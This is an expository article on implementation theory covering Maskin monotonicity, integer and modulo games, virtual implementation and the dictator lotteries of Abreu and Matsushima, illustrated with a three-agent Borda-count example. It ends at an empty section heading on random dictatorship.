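# Abreu–Matsushima mechanisms: small-probability lotteries, small fines and virtual implementation

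## The implementation problem and the trouble with unwanted equilibria

An Abreu–Matsushima mechanism is a way to make a collective decision when only the participants know the facts that determine the right decision. In *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima (1992) proved that with three or more participants, and under very weak restrictions on their preferences, a planner can carry out any decision rule with probability as close to one as she likes. The mechanism uses a lottery, which takes effect with small probability, to make it strictly best for each participant to report their own preferences truthfully. Small fines then give participants a reason to report everything else truthfully too.

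The theorem belongs to implementation theory, a part of mechanism design. Eric Maskin's Nobel lecture *Mechanism Design* (2007) explains that the mechanism design theorist starts from a goal and looks for an institution that would attain it, whereas most economic theory starts from an institution and predicts its outcomes. The planner can't just order the best outcome because she usually doesn't know which one it is, and the people who do know have interests of their own.

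### The planner's problem

Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, uses the example of a house renovation. The owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but a court enforcing their contract cannot check. The two parties can still write a contract under which their later statements lead the court to the right result, and the question is which results they can secure this way.

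The people in such a problem are the agents. A state is a description of their preferences over the possible outcomes. A social choice function, or rule for short, assigns to each state the outcome that the planner wants in that state. A mechanism consists of a set of messages for each agent and a function g that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. The planner commits to g in advance, and the agents then send their messages simultaneously. Under complete information, all the agents know the state and know that the others know it, but the planner does not. This is a strong assumption, and it is most plausible when a few people have dealt with each other closely, like the owner and the contractor.

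Suppose there are three agents, three outcomes (a, b and c) and two states (θ and θ′). Each agent gets utility 2 from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their third.

| | Utility 2 | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 in state θ | a | b | c |
| Agent 1 in state θ′ | a | c | b |
| Agent 2 in both states | c | a | b |
| Agent 3 in both states | b | c | a |

The planner wants to follow the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each outcome points for its place in each agent's ranking (here 2, 1 and 0) and selects the outcome with the highest total. Ties go to the outcome earliest in the alphabet. In θ all three outcomes total 3, so the rule selects a. In θ′ the totals are 3 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c, so it selects c. The two states differ only in how agent 1 ranks b against c. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) recall in *Implementation Theory* that Borda knew voters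 could manipulate the count and meant it only for "honest men".

Once lotteries are allowed, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 do more than rank the outcomes. Expected utility theory assumes that agent i values a lottery f at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes, which is the sum of f(x)uᵢ(x) over all x, where f(x) is the probability of outcome x. So in state θ agent 1 is indifferent between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c, since both are worth 1. The assumption also implies that even tiny probabilities count in proportion to their size. If a one-in-a-million chance of c becomes a one-in-a-million chance of b, agent 1's expected utility in θ rises by a millionth of a unit, so agent 1 strictly prefers the change.

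### How the agents might play

To predict a mechanism's outcome, the planner needs a theory of how people will play it. The most common is Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium because no driver gains by switching sides alone, and so is everyone driving on the right. An agent using a mixed strategy chooses among messages at random, much as a goalkeeper might choose which way to dive. In a mixed equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing their own randomisation, given how the others randomise.

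Dominance requires agents to guess less about what others will do. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the others do. It weakly dominates the other if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. Maskin's lecture gives an example with two energy consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right. Top and Left lead to oil, Top and Right to coal, Bottom and Left to nuclear power, and Bottom and Right to gas. In one of the two states, Alice's ranking from best to worst is gas, oil, coal, nuclear, and Bob's is nuclear, oil, coal, gas. Left then strictly dominates Right for Bob, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Once Alice has ruled out Right, she plays Top because she prefers oil to nuclear power.

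That is iterated deletion in two rounds. In general, the procedure removes every strictly dominated strategy, then every strategy that is strictly dominated in the smaller game that remains, and continues until no more can be removed. The strategies left are called iteratively undominated. Kunimoto and Serrano specify that the phrase refers to strict dominance, since authors also use iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. The distinction matters because no belief about the other players' choices can justify a strictly dominated strategy, while a weakly dominated one may be a best reply to some beliefs.

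Suppose the planner in the Borda example asks each agent to report the state, θ or θ′, and follows the majority, choosing a if at least two agents report θ and c if at least two report θ′. Honest reporting by all three is a Nash equilibrium in both states, because a third report can't change the outcome when the other two match. For the same reason, a unanimous lie is also an equilibrium. If the state is θ′ and everybody reports θ, the planner wrongly chooses a. Agents 2 and 3 would both prefer c, but if either switched alone, they would be outvoted two to one.

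The problem is more than a coordination failure, because agents 2 and 3 prefer c to a in both states. For each of them, reporting θ′ weakly dominates reporting θ, since it makes no difference when the other two agree and yields c when they split. If both avoid weakly dominated strategies, the outcome is always c, so in state θ the honest equilibrium is the one that looks fragile. Counting votes differently would not help if the planner still chose only between a and c. No agent's preference between those two outcomes changes from θ to θ′, so the agents would face the same game, with the same equilibria, in both states. Distinguishing the states therefore requires using b, an outcome the rule never prescribes.

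Implementation theorists therefore ask for more than a good equilibrium. A mechanism fully implements a rule if, in every state, the game has a solution and every solution gives the outcome that the rule prescribes. The solutions are whatever the planner's theory of play predicts, such as Nash equilibria or iteratively undominated strategies. In both states, the majority mechanism has an honest equilibrium with the right outcome, which economists call partial implementation. It fails full implementation because each state also has an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

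Mechanisms that give every agent a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, are attractive but mostly unavailable. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if voters may have any strict ranking and at least three outcomes can win, only dictatorial voting rules make honesty a dominant strategy. Much of the later literature therefore uses Nash equilibrium instead.

### Maskin monotonicity

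Maskin found the condition that governs full implementation in Nash equilibrium, now called Maskin monotonicity. It first appeared in a 1977 working paper, later published as Maskin (1999), *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*. A rule satisfies the condition if, whenever it prescribes an outcome in one state, it also prescribes that outcome in every other state where the outcome has not fallen relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking.

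To prove that every implementable rule has this property, suppose some mechanism implements a rule that prescribes a in state θ. Then some combination of messages m is an equilibrium in θ and leads to a. Let Lᵢ(a, θ) be the set of outcomes that agent i likes no better than a in θ. Since nobody gains by deviating from m, every outcome that agent i could obtain by changing only their own message lies in Lᵢ(a, θ). Now consider a state θ′ in which a has not fallen relative to any other outcome in any agent's ranking. Each set Lᵢ(a, θ′) then contains all of Lᵢ(a, θ), so nobody gains by deviating from m in θ′ either. This makes m an equilibrium in θ′, where it still leads to a. Under full implementation, every equilibrium must lead to an outcome that the rule prescribes, so the rule must prescribe a in θ′.

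An equivalent wording makes the agents' role clearer. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) uses the common terms "whistle-blower" and "test allocation". Suppose all the agents pretend that the state is θ when it is really θ′, and the two states call for different outcomes. Some agent, the whistle-blower, must be able to expose the pretence by asking for an alternative, the test allocation. The whistle-blower must strictly prefer this alternative to the outcome prescribed for θ if the true state is θ′, but not if it is θ. The second requirement keeps the whistle-blower from objecting when everyone is honest.

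The Borda example has no such person for one of its two lies, that the state is θ when it is really θ′. The rule prescribes a in θ. Agent 1 ranks a first in both states, and agents 2 and 3 have the same rankings in both, so a doesn't fall in anyone's ranking between θ and θ′. Monotonicity would therefore require the rule to keep a in θ′, but the Borda count switches to c because c rises above b in agent 1's ranking. No mechanism can avoid this problem, because any equilibrium that yields a in θ is also an equilibrium in θ′, where agent 1 still gets its first choice and the other two have the same incentives as before. Agent 1 can expose the opposite lie, that the state is θ′ when it is really θ, by asking for b in place of c.

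Lotteries over the three outcomes do not make exact implementation possible, because no lottery is better for an agent than their first choice. Fines do not help either, but rewards would. Outcome c together with a payment worth 1.5 units of utility is worth 1.5 to agent 1 in θ and 2.5 in θ′, so agent 1 would prefer it to a in θ′ but not in θ. The impossibility in the example therefore applies to a planner who can choose outcomes, randomise and fine, but cannot pay agents.

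Single-valued rules over a finite set of candidates very often fail the monotonicity test. Maskin and Sjostrom report that if voters may have any strict ranking, and at least three candidates can each win in some state, a monotonic rule must be dictatorial. The same conclusion holds for implementation in dominant strategies. Monotonicity is easier to satisfy in economic settings. When people divide up goods, for instance, the rule that picks the outcomes of a competitive market is monotonic after a slight adjustment.

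Maskin's second theorem is a partial converse. With at least three agents, a monotonic rule is implementable in Nash equilibrium if it also satisfies "no veto power", which requires the rule to include every outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first. In the Borda example, no veto power holds trivially because no two of the three agents ever share a first choice, so monotonicity is the only obstacle.

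The proof builds a mechanism that works for every qualifying rule. In the version Maskin and Sjostrom present, each agent announces an outcome, a state, and a whole number between 1 and the number of agents. If all announce the same outcome and state, and the rule prescribes that outcome in that state, the planner carries it out. If exactly one agent dissents, the planner adopts the dissenter's proposed outcome only if, in the state the others announced, it would be no better for the dissenter than the outcome they agreed on. This lets a whistle-blower object, but it requires at least three agents, because with two the planner could not tell which had dissented. In all other cases, the announced numbers determine whose proposal she adopts.

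This mechanism has no unwanted equilibria. If all the agents agree on a lie, each can deviate to get any outcome that would be no better for them than the current one if the lie were true. Unless the current outcome is also right for the true state, monotonicity implies that at least one agent prefers one of these alternatives and will deviate. If the agents disagree, all but at most one of them can enter the contest of numbers, win it, and choose their favourite outcome. In equilibrium, these agents must therefore already have their favourite outcome, which is right by no veto power.

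### Integer games and modulo games

The second step relies heavily on the contest of numbers, which is the part of the construction that drew objections. The contest comes in two forms. In an integer game, each agent names any whole number, and whoever names the highest picks the outcome. If two agents want different things, there is no equilibrium, because the loser can always name a higher number. In a modulo game, the numbers come from a finite list. For example, three agents each name 1, 2 or 3, the planner divides the sum by three, and the remainder determines the winner. If the agents want different things, there is again no equilibrium in pure strategies, because any loser can win by changing their number.

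Both devices remove bad equilibria by making disagreement lead to a game with no equilibrium. Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, called such features "questionable" and described the constructions as "tail-chasing". The complaint has some force even on the theory's own terms. A planner who relies on Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour has no prediction for people in an integer game, where there is always a better reply and so no best one. She therefore has little basis for inferring that they will stay out of it.

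Jackson sharpened the point with two results under a different theory of play, in which agents merely avoid weakly dominated strategies. If the planner may use any mechanism, she can implement every rule in this way, given a basic condition on preferences. This result depends on mechanisms with unending chains of strategies, each dominated by the next, so that unwanted strategies drop out without any sensible one to replace them. Jackson then restricted attention to bounded mechanisms, a class that includes all finite mechanisms, in which every dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated one. The single-valued rules that bounded mechanisms can implement are exactly those for which honesty is a dominant strategy. When agents may have any strict ranking over three or more outcomes, this again leads to dictatorship.

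Modulo games are finite, so this criticism does not apply to them, but they can have unwanted mixed equilibria. Suppose the three agents of the Borda example play the modulo game by itself, each choosing 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Whatever number one agent names, the other two agents' random choices make the remainder equally likely to favour any of the three, so no agent can gain by choosing differently. This mixed equilibrium yields a, b and c with probability one third each, so in either state the outcome is wrong with probability two thirds. Maskin and Sjostrom acknowledge that most of the literature had checked only pure equilibria, and that the mixed equilibria of the general mechanism need not give outcomes that the rule prescribes.

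Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, use a result of John Harsanyi's to explain why mixed equilibria shouldn't be dismissed as a technicality. A mixed equilibrium can be the limit of pure equilibria in nearby games where the players are slightly unsure of one another's preferences. A planner who ignores mixed equilibria under complete information may therefore face pure equilibria close to them when information is slightly incomplete.

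A better defence is that nobody proposed these mechanisms for use. Maskin and Sjostrom say that the mechanisms are meant to show which rules can be implemented at all, not to be realistic, and that simpler designs are left to particular applications. That is reasonable so long as simpler designs exist, but for a long time the evidence on this was discouraging. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux observe that in general environments the sufficiency of monotonicity rests only on integer games and similar devices. Jackson gives an example, cited by Chen and colleagues, of a monotonic rule that no finite mechanism can implement once mixed equilibria count, so the odd constructions were not always a matter of convenience. Chen and colleagues go on to prove that finite mechanisms can implement every monotonic rule when lotteries and payments are available.

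Other theorists tried to avoid the monotonicity requirement by using narrower solution concepts than Nash equilibrium. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that almost any rule can be implemented if agents move in sequence and play sensible strategies at every stage. But later work by Aghion, Fudenberg and others, described in the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), showed that if a rule is not monotonic, an arbitrarily small departure from common knowledge is enough to give any such mechanism equilibria with undesirable outcomes.

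Abreu and Matsushima published their answer in 1992, the same year as Jackson's critique, and were blunter about the existing work. They wrote that the literature was "compromised" by integer games and by modulo constructions "with mixed strategies arbitrarily excluded". They used only finite mechanisms, let the planner use lotteries to approximate the rule rather than match it exactly, and relied on the iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. No Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, gives any probability to a strategy that this deletion removes. If only messages that lead to the intended outcome survive, there are no unwanted equilibria, so the planner does not need an integer game to eliminate them.

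## Virtual implementation: getting the right outcome with probability close to one

In the Borda example, only agent 1 could expose the false claim that the state is θ, and agent 1 has no reason to, because that claim gives them their favourite outcome. The planner can remove this obstacle by accepting a small probability of the wrong outcome. Suppose she responds to a unanimous report of θ by choosing a with probability 98% and b and c with probability 1% each. Agent 1 could now gain from a change to the lottery, and the change they would ask for depends on how they rank b against c, which is the only difference between the two states.

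### What counts as close

A lottery over k outcomes is a list of probabilities p = (p₁, …, pₖ) that add up to one. Serrano and Maskin and Sjostrom measure the distance between two lotteries p and q in the same way as the distance between two points in space:

d(p, q) = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₖ − qₖ)²]

Two rules f and h are ε-close if d(f(θ), h(θ)) < ε in every state θ. A rule f is virtually implementable in Nash equilibrium if, for every ε > 0, some mechanism fully implements a rule that is ε-close to f. The approximation applies only to the rule, because the mechanism must still fully implement the nearby rule.

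The planner chooses the tolerance ε before designing the mechanism, so a smaller ε may require a different mechanism. She can make ε as small as she likes, but not zero, which would be exact implementation.

It is easiest to think of ε as the probability that the planner departs from the rule, though this isn't quite the same number as the distance. For example, if the rule selects a with certainty and she uses the lottery (1 − ε, ε/2, ε/2) instead, the distance is about 1.22ε. The two shrink together, so the same rules are virtually implementable under either measure. *Direct Mechanisms, Virtual Implementation, and Majority-Proofness* (Matsushima, 2002) requires the probability of each outcome to be within ε of the intended one, which also leaves the set of virtually implementable rules unchanged.

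### The theorem and its assumptions

Matsushima introduced this notion of approximation in a 1988 article. *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (Sen and Abreu, 1991) developed it further. Serrano credits Matsushima and the Sen–Abreu team with reaching the main result independently. Sen and Abreu restated Maskin's problem by treating a rule as a map from preferences to lotteries, with sure outcomes as a special case. They proved that with at least three people and mild restrictions on preferences, every rule is virtually implementable in Nash equilibrium.

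The version of the theorem in the two surveys assumes that there are finitely many basic outcomes and that the planner can use any lottery over them. There are at least three agents, and they evaluate lotteries by expected utility. No agent is indifferent among all the basic outcomes in any state. The rule must also be ordinal, meaning that if it prescribes different lotteries in two states, at least one agent ranks some pair of lotteries differently in those states.

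Ordinality is necessary whatever mechanism the planner uses. If nobody's ranking changes between two states, the agents face the same game in both, and any theory of play that depends only on their preferences predicts the same behaviour. Suppose the planner wants to maximise the sum of utilities, and in a third state agent 1's utilities are 20, 10 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0. The planner would now like to give agent 1's wishes ten times the weight, but she can't detect the change because every agent makes the same choices as before.

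Because the condition refers to lotteries, the rule may still depend on attitudes to risk. If agent 1's utility from b rose from 1 to 1.5, the ranking of the three outcomes would stay the same, but agent 1 would now prefer b for certain to a coin toss between a and c, and a mechanism can detect that change.

Ordinality and monotonicity both require somebody's preferences to change if the rule prescribes a different outcome. Monotonicity requires the change to involve the outcome the rule originally prescribed, while ordinality allows a change anywhere in the ranking, even between two lotteries the planner would never choose.

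### Why a small error removes the constraint

The proof in Serrano's survey starts by approximating the rule f with one that gives every outcome positive probability in every state. One way is to follow f with probability 1 − ε and otherwise pick one of the k basic outcomes uniformly at random, so that each has probability at least ε/k. A lottery's support is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability, so these lotteries have full support.

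Suppose the new rule prescribes p in state θ and something else in state θ′. By ordinality, there is an agent i and a pair of lotteries q and r such that i likes q at least as much as r in θ but strictly prefers r in θ′. Neither q nor r need have anything to do with p. The trick is to start from p and take a small step in the direction that leads from q to r:

p′ = p + λ(r − q), where λ is a small positive number.

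The probabilities in p′ still sum to one because the entries of r − q sum to zero. No probability is negative if λ is below ε/k, because every outcome started with at least ε/k. The step changes agent i's expected utility by λ times the difference between the utilities of r and q, which is zero or negative in θ and positive in θ′. Agent i can therefore act as the whistle-blower and ask for p′ when the others falsely report θ, but has no reason to ask for it when the report is true. The same argument works for any two states with different prescriptions, so the new rule is monotonic.

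With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes. Under expected utility, an agent's indifference curves are parallel straight lines across the triangle, and a change of preferences gives them a new slope or reverses the direction in which utility rises. At any point inside the triangle, such a change makes some nearby lottery better than that point when it was not better before. This can fail at a corner, because the whole triangle may lie on the worse side of both the old and the new indifference lines through it, as it does for agent 1 at corner a.

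Full support also guarantees no veto power, the other condition in Maskin's second theorem. An agent who is not indifferent among all the outcomes would always gain if the planner moved a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so no full-support lottery is that agent's favourite. If the planner uses only such lotteries, there is never one that all but one of the agents rank best, and the condition holds vacuously. Maskin's general mechanism then implements the new rule.

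In the Borda example, agent 1 values the lottery prescribed for θ and a suitable alternative as follows, where each lottery lists the probabilities of a, b and c in that order.

| | (1 − ε, ε/2, ε/2) | (1 − ε, 0, ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 in state θ | 2 − 1.5ε | 2 − 2ε |
| Agent 1 in state θ′ | 2 − 1.5ε | 2 − ε |

Agent 1 prefers the first lottery in θ and the second in θ′, by ε/2 in each case. Now let ε be 2%, and suppose that the state is θ′ but all three agents report θ. Agent 1 can dissent and propose the second lottery. The planner checks what this would be worth to agent 1 if the others were telling the truth, and finds that it would be worth 1.96, against 1.97 for the lottery already on the table. Since agent 1 could not be dissenting out of greed in state θ, she grants the request. In reality the request raises agent 1's utility from 1.97 to 1.98, so the unanimous lie is no longer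 an equilibrium. (Moving only part of b's probability to c would also work, and would keep all three outcomes possible.)

The small probability of a wrong outcome has to be present even when the agents agree. For agents with strict rankings, Olivier Bochet studied mechanisms that use lotteries only when the agents disagree, and found that Maskin monotonicity is again necessary.

### Indifferent agents and pairs of agents

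The theorem needs some version of the assumption that no agent is indifferent among all the outcomes. Suppose there is a possible state θ₀ in which every agent is indifferent among all of them. Every combination of messages is then an equilibrium in θ₀, since no deviation can make anyone better off. Full implementation requires all these equilibria to lead to a lottery close to f(θ₀), so the mechanism must produce such a lottery whatever the agents say. The same mechanism is used in every state, so f can be virtually implemented only if it is constant.

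One agent who cares may not be enough to avoid this. If the rule prescribes that agent's least preferred outcome in θ₀, the mechanism can never offer them anything noticeably better, whatever the indifferent agents say, and the same conclusion follows. With two such agents, at least one can win the contest of numbers whenever the agents disagree in Maskin's mechanism, and will always want to because no full-support lottery is their favourite. The theorem therefore holds as long as at least two agents in every state care about the outcome, even if the rest are indifferent.

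Two-agent societies are harder because the planner cannot tell who is lying when two reports conflict. Suppose that in one state the rule gives agent 1 their favourite outcome, x, which is agent 2's last choice. In another state it gives agent 2 their favourite, y, which is agent 1's last choice. The planner needs a result for the case where agent 1 acts as though the first state were true and agent 2 acts as though the second were. If the first state is true, the result must be x, because agent 2 would gain from the pretence if they got anything better. If the second state is true, the result must be y for the same reason. Virtual implementation allows the result to differ slightly from x or y, but no lottery is close to both.

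If some outcome is worse for both agents than anything the rule prescribes, the planner can solve the problem by threatening to impose it whenever the reports conflict. Serrano notes that such an outcome always exists in economic settings, where the planner can, for instance, leave both agents with nothing. Sen and Abreu found a necessary and sufficient condition for virtual implementation with two agents, which some rules do not satisfy. They describe it as simple, in contrast to the complicated conditions for exact implementation.

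### The objection from rare bad outcomes

Serrano applies the idea to the judgment of Solomon, in which Ann and Beth both claim a child. The true mother would rather let the other woman have the child than see it cut in two, while the impostor would rather see it cut in two than let the mother have it. Each woman reports twice who the mother is. If their first reports conflict, the king imposes an outcome that both women rank last. If all the reports name Ann, she gets the child with probability 1 − ε, and the king has it cut in two with probability ε.

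The possibility of cutting the child helps reveal the real mother. If Beth is the real mother and all the reports falsely name Ann, Beth can change her second report, which replaces half the chance of cutting with a chance that Ann gets the child. Beth would want that exchange only if she were the real mother. But the risk to the child remains even if both women tell the truth, as the mechanism is designed to make them do.

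The usual reply is that ε can be one in a million, and that people accept risks of that size every time they drive. If the planner judges outcomes by expected utility, as the theorem assumes the agents do, this is a fair answer, because the cost of the error shrinks in proportion to its probability. It doesn't help a planner who is under an absolute prohibition. A court that may not order a certain punishment may not order it one time in a million either. (Whether anyone would believe that she would carry out a dreadful draw is a further problem.)

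A better reply is that the proof uses full support only for convenience, and the planner can often confine the error to outcomes she finds acceptable. In the Borda example, she can choose c with certainty in θ′, because agent 1 can already expose a false report of θ′. In θ she needs only a small chance of b, which agent 1 will want to exchange for a chance of c if the state is really θ′.

A small chance of c instead would not work. Agent 1 would then have no chance of b to give up, and any lottery they would prefer in θ′ would also be better for them in θ, so asking for it would not be evidence that the state is θ′. If b is the outcome that the planner cannot accept, she again cannot implement the Borda rule, even if she allows a small error.

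Bochet and Maniquet (2010), in *Virtual Nash implementation with admissible support*, treat the general problem by letting the planner specify which outcomes may receive positive probability in equilibrium. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for virtual implementation under this restriction. The condition applies jointly to the rule and the admissible outcomes, since a set of outcomes that is adequate for one rule may be inadequate for another. They also examine the two restrictions that an economist would most naturally impose on the errors. The first is efficiency, meaning that no alternative would be better for everybody, and the second is individual rationality, meaning that nobody ends up worse off than if they had refused to take part.

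The most cautious planner would require the equilibrium in every state to lead either to the right outcome or to a fixed status quo. *An impossibility result for virtual implementation with status quo* (Artemov, 2014) shows that if a rule respects unanimity and can be implemented under this requirement, one agent is a dictator, who gets their favourite outcome whenever everybody prefers it to the status quo. This is close to the dictatorship results that originally led theorists to approximation. *Safe Implementation* (2023) has more mixed results for planners who must keep outcomes within acceptable limits. Its conditions are quite permissive in important economic applications, but can be very demanding when agents may have a rich variety of preferences.

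The objection is therefore serious for some uses of virtual implementation, but not all. The theorem is enough for a planner who can accept a rare mistake of any kind, but a planner who can accept only some mistakes has to check whether those are the ones that separate the states.

### Closeness in probability and closeness in welfare

The definition measures distance between probabilities, but a planner presumably cares about how the outcomes affect people. Suppose b would lower agent 3's utility by a million units, while the other outcomes differ by one or two units. A 1% chance of b then lowers agent 3's expected utility by about ten thousand units, even though the lottery (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) is only 0.024 away from choosing a for certain.

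If D is the largest difference in utility between any two outcomes, then shifting a probability of ε lowers an agent's expected utility by at most εD. For a fixed problem with finitely many outcomes and states, a planner can always keep everybody's loss below δ by setting ε below δ/D, so closeness in probability does bring closeness in expected utility. However, she needs to know roughly how large D is, which the definition does not specify. The bound also does not account for values that an average fails to capture, such as a belief that nobody should end up with a disaster that others have escaped.

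Another way to answer the objection is to measure the approximation in utility from the start. *Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting* (Babichenko and Schulman, 2018) does this for two people who want to avoid inefficient outcomes. In ordinary approval voting, each person approves any number of alternatives, and the winner is drawn at random from those with the most approvals. In the paper's example, four alternatives give the two players utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.9, 0.9) and (2/3, 2/3). If player 1 approves the first and fourth while player 2 approves the second and fourth, the fourth wins. Both would be better off with the third, but neither gains by being the only one to approve it, so they remain in a bad equilibrium.

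Babichenko and Schulman modify the mechanism so that, when the two players approve at least one alternative in common, it picks one of the shared alternatives with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ it picks at random from everything that either player approved. In the bad equilibrium, that second draw is worth about 0.56 to player 1. If player 1 also approves the third alternative, the draw's value rises to about 0.64, so player 1 has a reason to approve that alternative whether or not player 2 does. Babichenko and Schulman prove that every pure equilibrium of the modified game is efficient to within δ, meaning that no alternative would give both players more than δ in extra utility. Hurwicz and Schmeidler had earlier proved that only dictatorial rules guarantee exact efficiency.

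This result is narrower than virtual implementation of an arbitrary rule. It covers only pure equilibria, and Babichenko and Schulman show that it doesn't extend to three or more players. But people could actually play the game, and the guarantee is in units that matter to them. Babichenko and Schulman also point out that the mistake need not be deliberate, because ordinary approval voting produces almost the same lottery if each yes-or-no message has a small chance of getting garbled on its way to the mechanism.

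### What the theorem left unsolved

Sen and Abreu's theorem greatly enlarged the set of rules a planner could implement, but she still needed the odd games that implementation theorists had been using. The short proof above uses Maskin's general mechanism, in which agents can compete by naming numbers. Maskin and Sjostrom warn that the mechanisms in the original articles were better behaved than this proof suggests. Even so, by Matsushima's own later account, his 1988 article combined approximation with a modulo game and dealt only with pure equilibria. Its one simplification was that each agent had to report only their own preferences and those of two neighbours.

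Virtual implementation sometimes needs no such devices. In the 2002 paper, Matsushima considered direct mechanisms, in which each agent names a state and has no spare messages for starting a contest. With four or more agents, a direct mechanism can virtually implement any rule that is "majority-proof". A rule is majority-proof if, in every state, the agents other than agent 1 who like the prescribed outcome at least as much as agent 1's favourite make up more than half of all the agents. The assumptions are stronger than Sen and Abreu's. For example, every agent's preferences must differ between any two states, which excludes the Borda example because the preferences of agents 2 and 3 don't vary with the state there. Matsushima also did not check for unwanted mixed equilibria.

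*Virtual implementation by bounded mechanisms* (Jain and Lombardi, 2019) shows that, under a restriction on preferences and with at least three agents, a bounded mechanism can virtually implement any rule in both pure and mixed Nash equilibrium. The mechanism does not rely on infinite chains of strategies in which each is dominated by the next. *Continuous virtual implementation* (Jain and Lombardi, 2021) extends the approach to agents whose preferences are only close to being common knowledge.

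Abreu and Matsushima had already solved the problem of mixed equilibria in 1992 for rules that prescribe a single lottery in each state. Their result for Nash equilibrium was a corollary of their theorem on iterated deletion.

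## Dictator lotteries: how a small probability makes honest reports strictly best

Iterated deletion can only start if some message is strictly dominated from the outset. The majority mechanism for the Borda example has no such message, because an agent's report makes no difference when the other two agree. Abreu and Matsushima start the process by asking agents to report their own preferences and, with a small probability, letting one agent's report alone determine the outcome. The planner then gives that agent a lottery from a menu, rather than simply their favourite outcome. She designs the menu so that a false report always leads to a worse lottery than a true one.

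Matsushima (2002), in *Plurality Mechanisms, Virtual Implementation, and Condorcet-Decisiveness*, calls this "constrained random dictatorship" and traces it to his 1988 article. The lotteries on the menu are now usually called dictator lotteries.

### The lemma

An agent's type is their preferences over lotteries. In the Borda example agent 1 has two types, one for each state, while agents 2 and 3 have one type each. A menu of dictator lotteries for agent i contains a lottery yᵢ(t) for every type t, such that

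uᵢ(yᵢ(t), t) > uᵢ(yᵢ(t′), t) for any two different types t and t′.

Here uᵢ(y, t) is the expected utility that type t gets from lottery y. In words, each type strictly prefers the lottery meant for it.

Such menus are easy to find when the planner can use money. In an example from *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, a buyer values a good at either 20 or 12, and the menu is a posted price between the two values, 15. A buyer who reports the high value gets the good at that price, and one who reports the low value gets nothing and pays nothing. Reporting honestly gives the high type 5 instead of 0, and the low type 0 instead of a loss of 3.

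A lemma in Abreu and Matsushima's 1992 article shows that dictator lotteries exist, even without money, for any agent with finitely many types, provided that no two types have the same preferences over lotteries and no type is indifferent among all the outcomes. Chen and colleagues use this lemma in their own construction.

One way to prove this is to build the menu explicitly. Suppose there are k outcomes, and let v be the list of utilities that type t assigns to them. Subtract the average utility v̄ from each entry to get a new list w, whose entries sum to zero. Then divide w by its length ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + wₖ²) to get a list ŵ of length one. (This is possible because w is zero only for a type that is indifferent among all the outcomes.) The lottery for type t starts from equal probabilities and moves a short way in the direction ŵ:

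y(t) = (1/k, …, 1/k) + rŵ, where r is a small positive number, the same for all types.

The probabilities sum to one because the entries of ŵ sum to zero. If r is at most 1/k, no probability is negative, because ŵ has length one and so has no entry below −1.

Now suppose type t falsely reports t′, whose list of length one is ŵ′. Let ŵ·ŵ′ be the sum of the products of the corresponding entries. The lie gives type t an expected utility of v̄ + r‖w‖(ŵ·ŵ′), while the truth gives v̄ + r‖w‖, because ŵ·ŵ = 1. The gain from honesty is therefore

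r‖w‖(1 − ŵ·ŵ′).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ŵ·ŵ′ is at most one, and it equals one only if ŵ and ŵ′ are identical. In that case, one type's utilities would be a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, so both types would have the same preferences over lotteries. Different types have different preferences, so the gain is positive for any two different types. Since there are finitely many types, the smallest gain, γ, is also positive.

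With three outcomes, the lotteries on the menu lie on a circle around the centre of the triangle of all lotteries. Each type's favourite is the point on the circle furthest in the direction in which its utility rises, and this direction differs between types.

### The menu for agent 1

In state θ agent 1's utilities for a, b and c are (2, 1, 0), and subtracting the average gives (1, 0, −1). In θ′ the utilities are (2, 0, 1), and subtracting the average gives (1, −1, 0). Both resulting vectors have length √2. Setting r to 0.3√2, or about 0.42, moves a probability of 0.3 from the agent's worst outcome to their best. This r is above 1/3, but every probability stays positive because no entry of either ŵ is below −0.71. Agent 1 values the resulting lotteries as follows.

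| | Report θ: (0.633, 0.333, 0.033) | Report θ′: (0.633, 0.033, 0.333) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 in state θ | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Agent 1 in state θ′ | 1.3 | 1.6 |

In both states, agent 1 gets utility 1.6 from telling the truth and 1.3 from lying, so γ = 0.3. If the planner uses this menu with probability 0.01, honesty raises agent 1's expected utility by 0.003.

### How much the assumptions exclude

Under complete information, the requirement that types have different preferences does not restrict the planner. If two lists of utilities represent the same preferences, she can treat them as one type, because an ordinal rule never requires her to tell them apart. The requirement matters more when agents are unsure of each other's preferences, but even then it rarely fails. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2007), in *Robust Virtual Implementation with Incomplete Information*, point out that a corresponding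 condition holds generically when there are at least three alternatives, meaning that it fails only by exact coincidence.

γ is above zero because there are finitely many types. With infinitely many, every type would still strictly prefer to be honest, but types with almost the same preferences would gain almost nothing from telling the truth. Even one extra type can lower γ substantially. Suppose agent 1 might also have utilities of (2, 1.5, 0), which rank the outcomes as in θ but put b higher on the scale. With r at 1/3, which keeps all the probabilities positive, γ falls to about 0.018.

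Total indifference remains an obstacle, as it was for virtual implementation in Nash equilibrium.

### Random dictatorship and other menus

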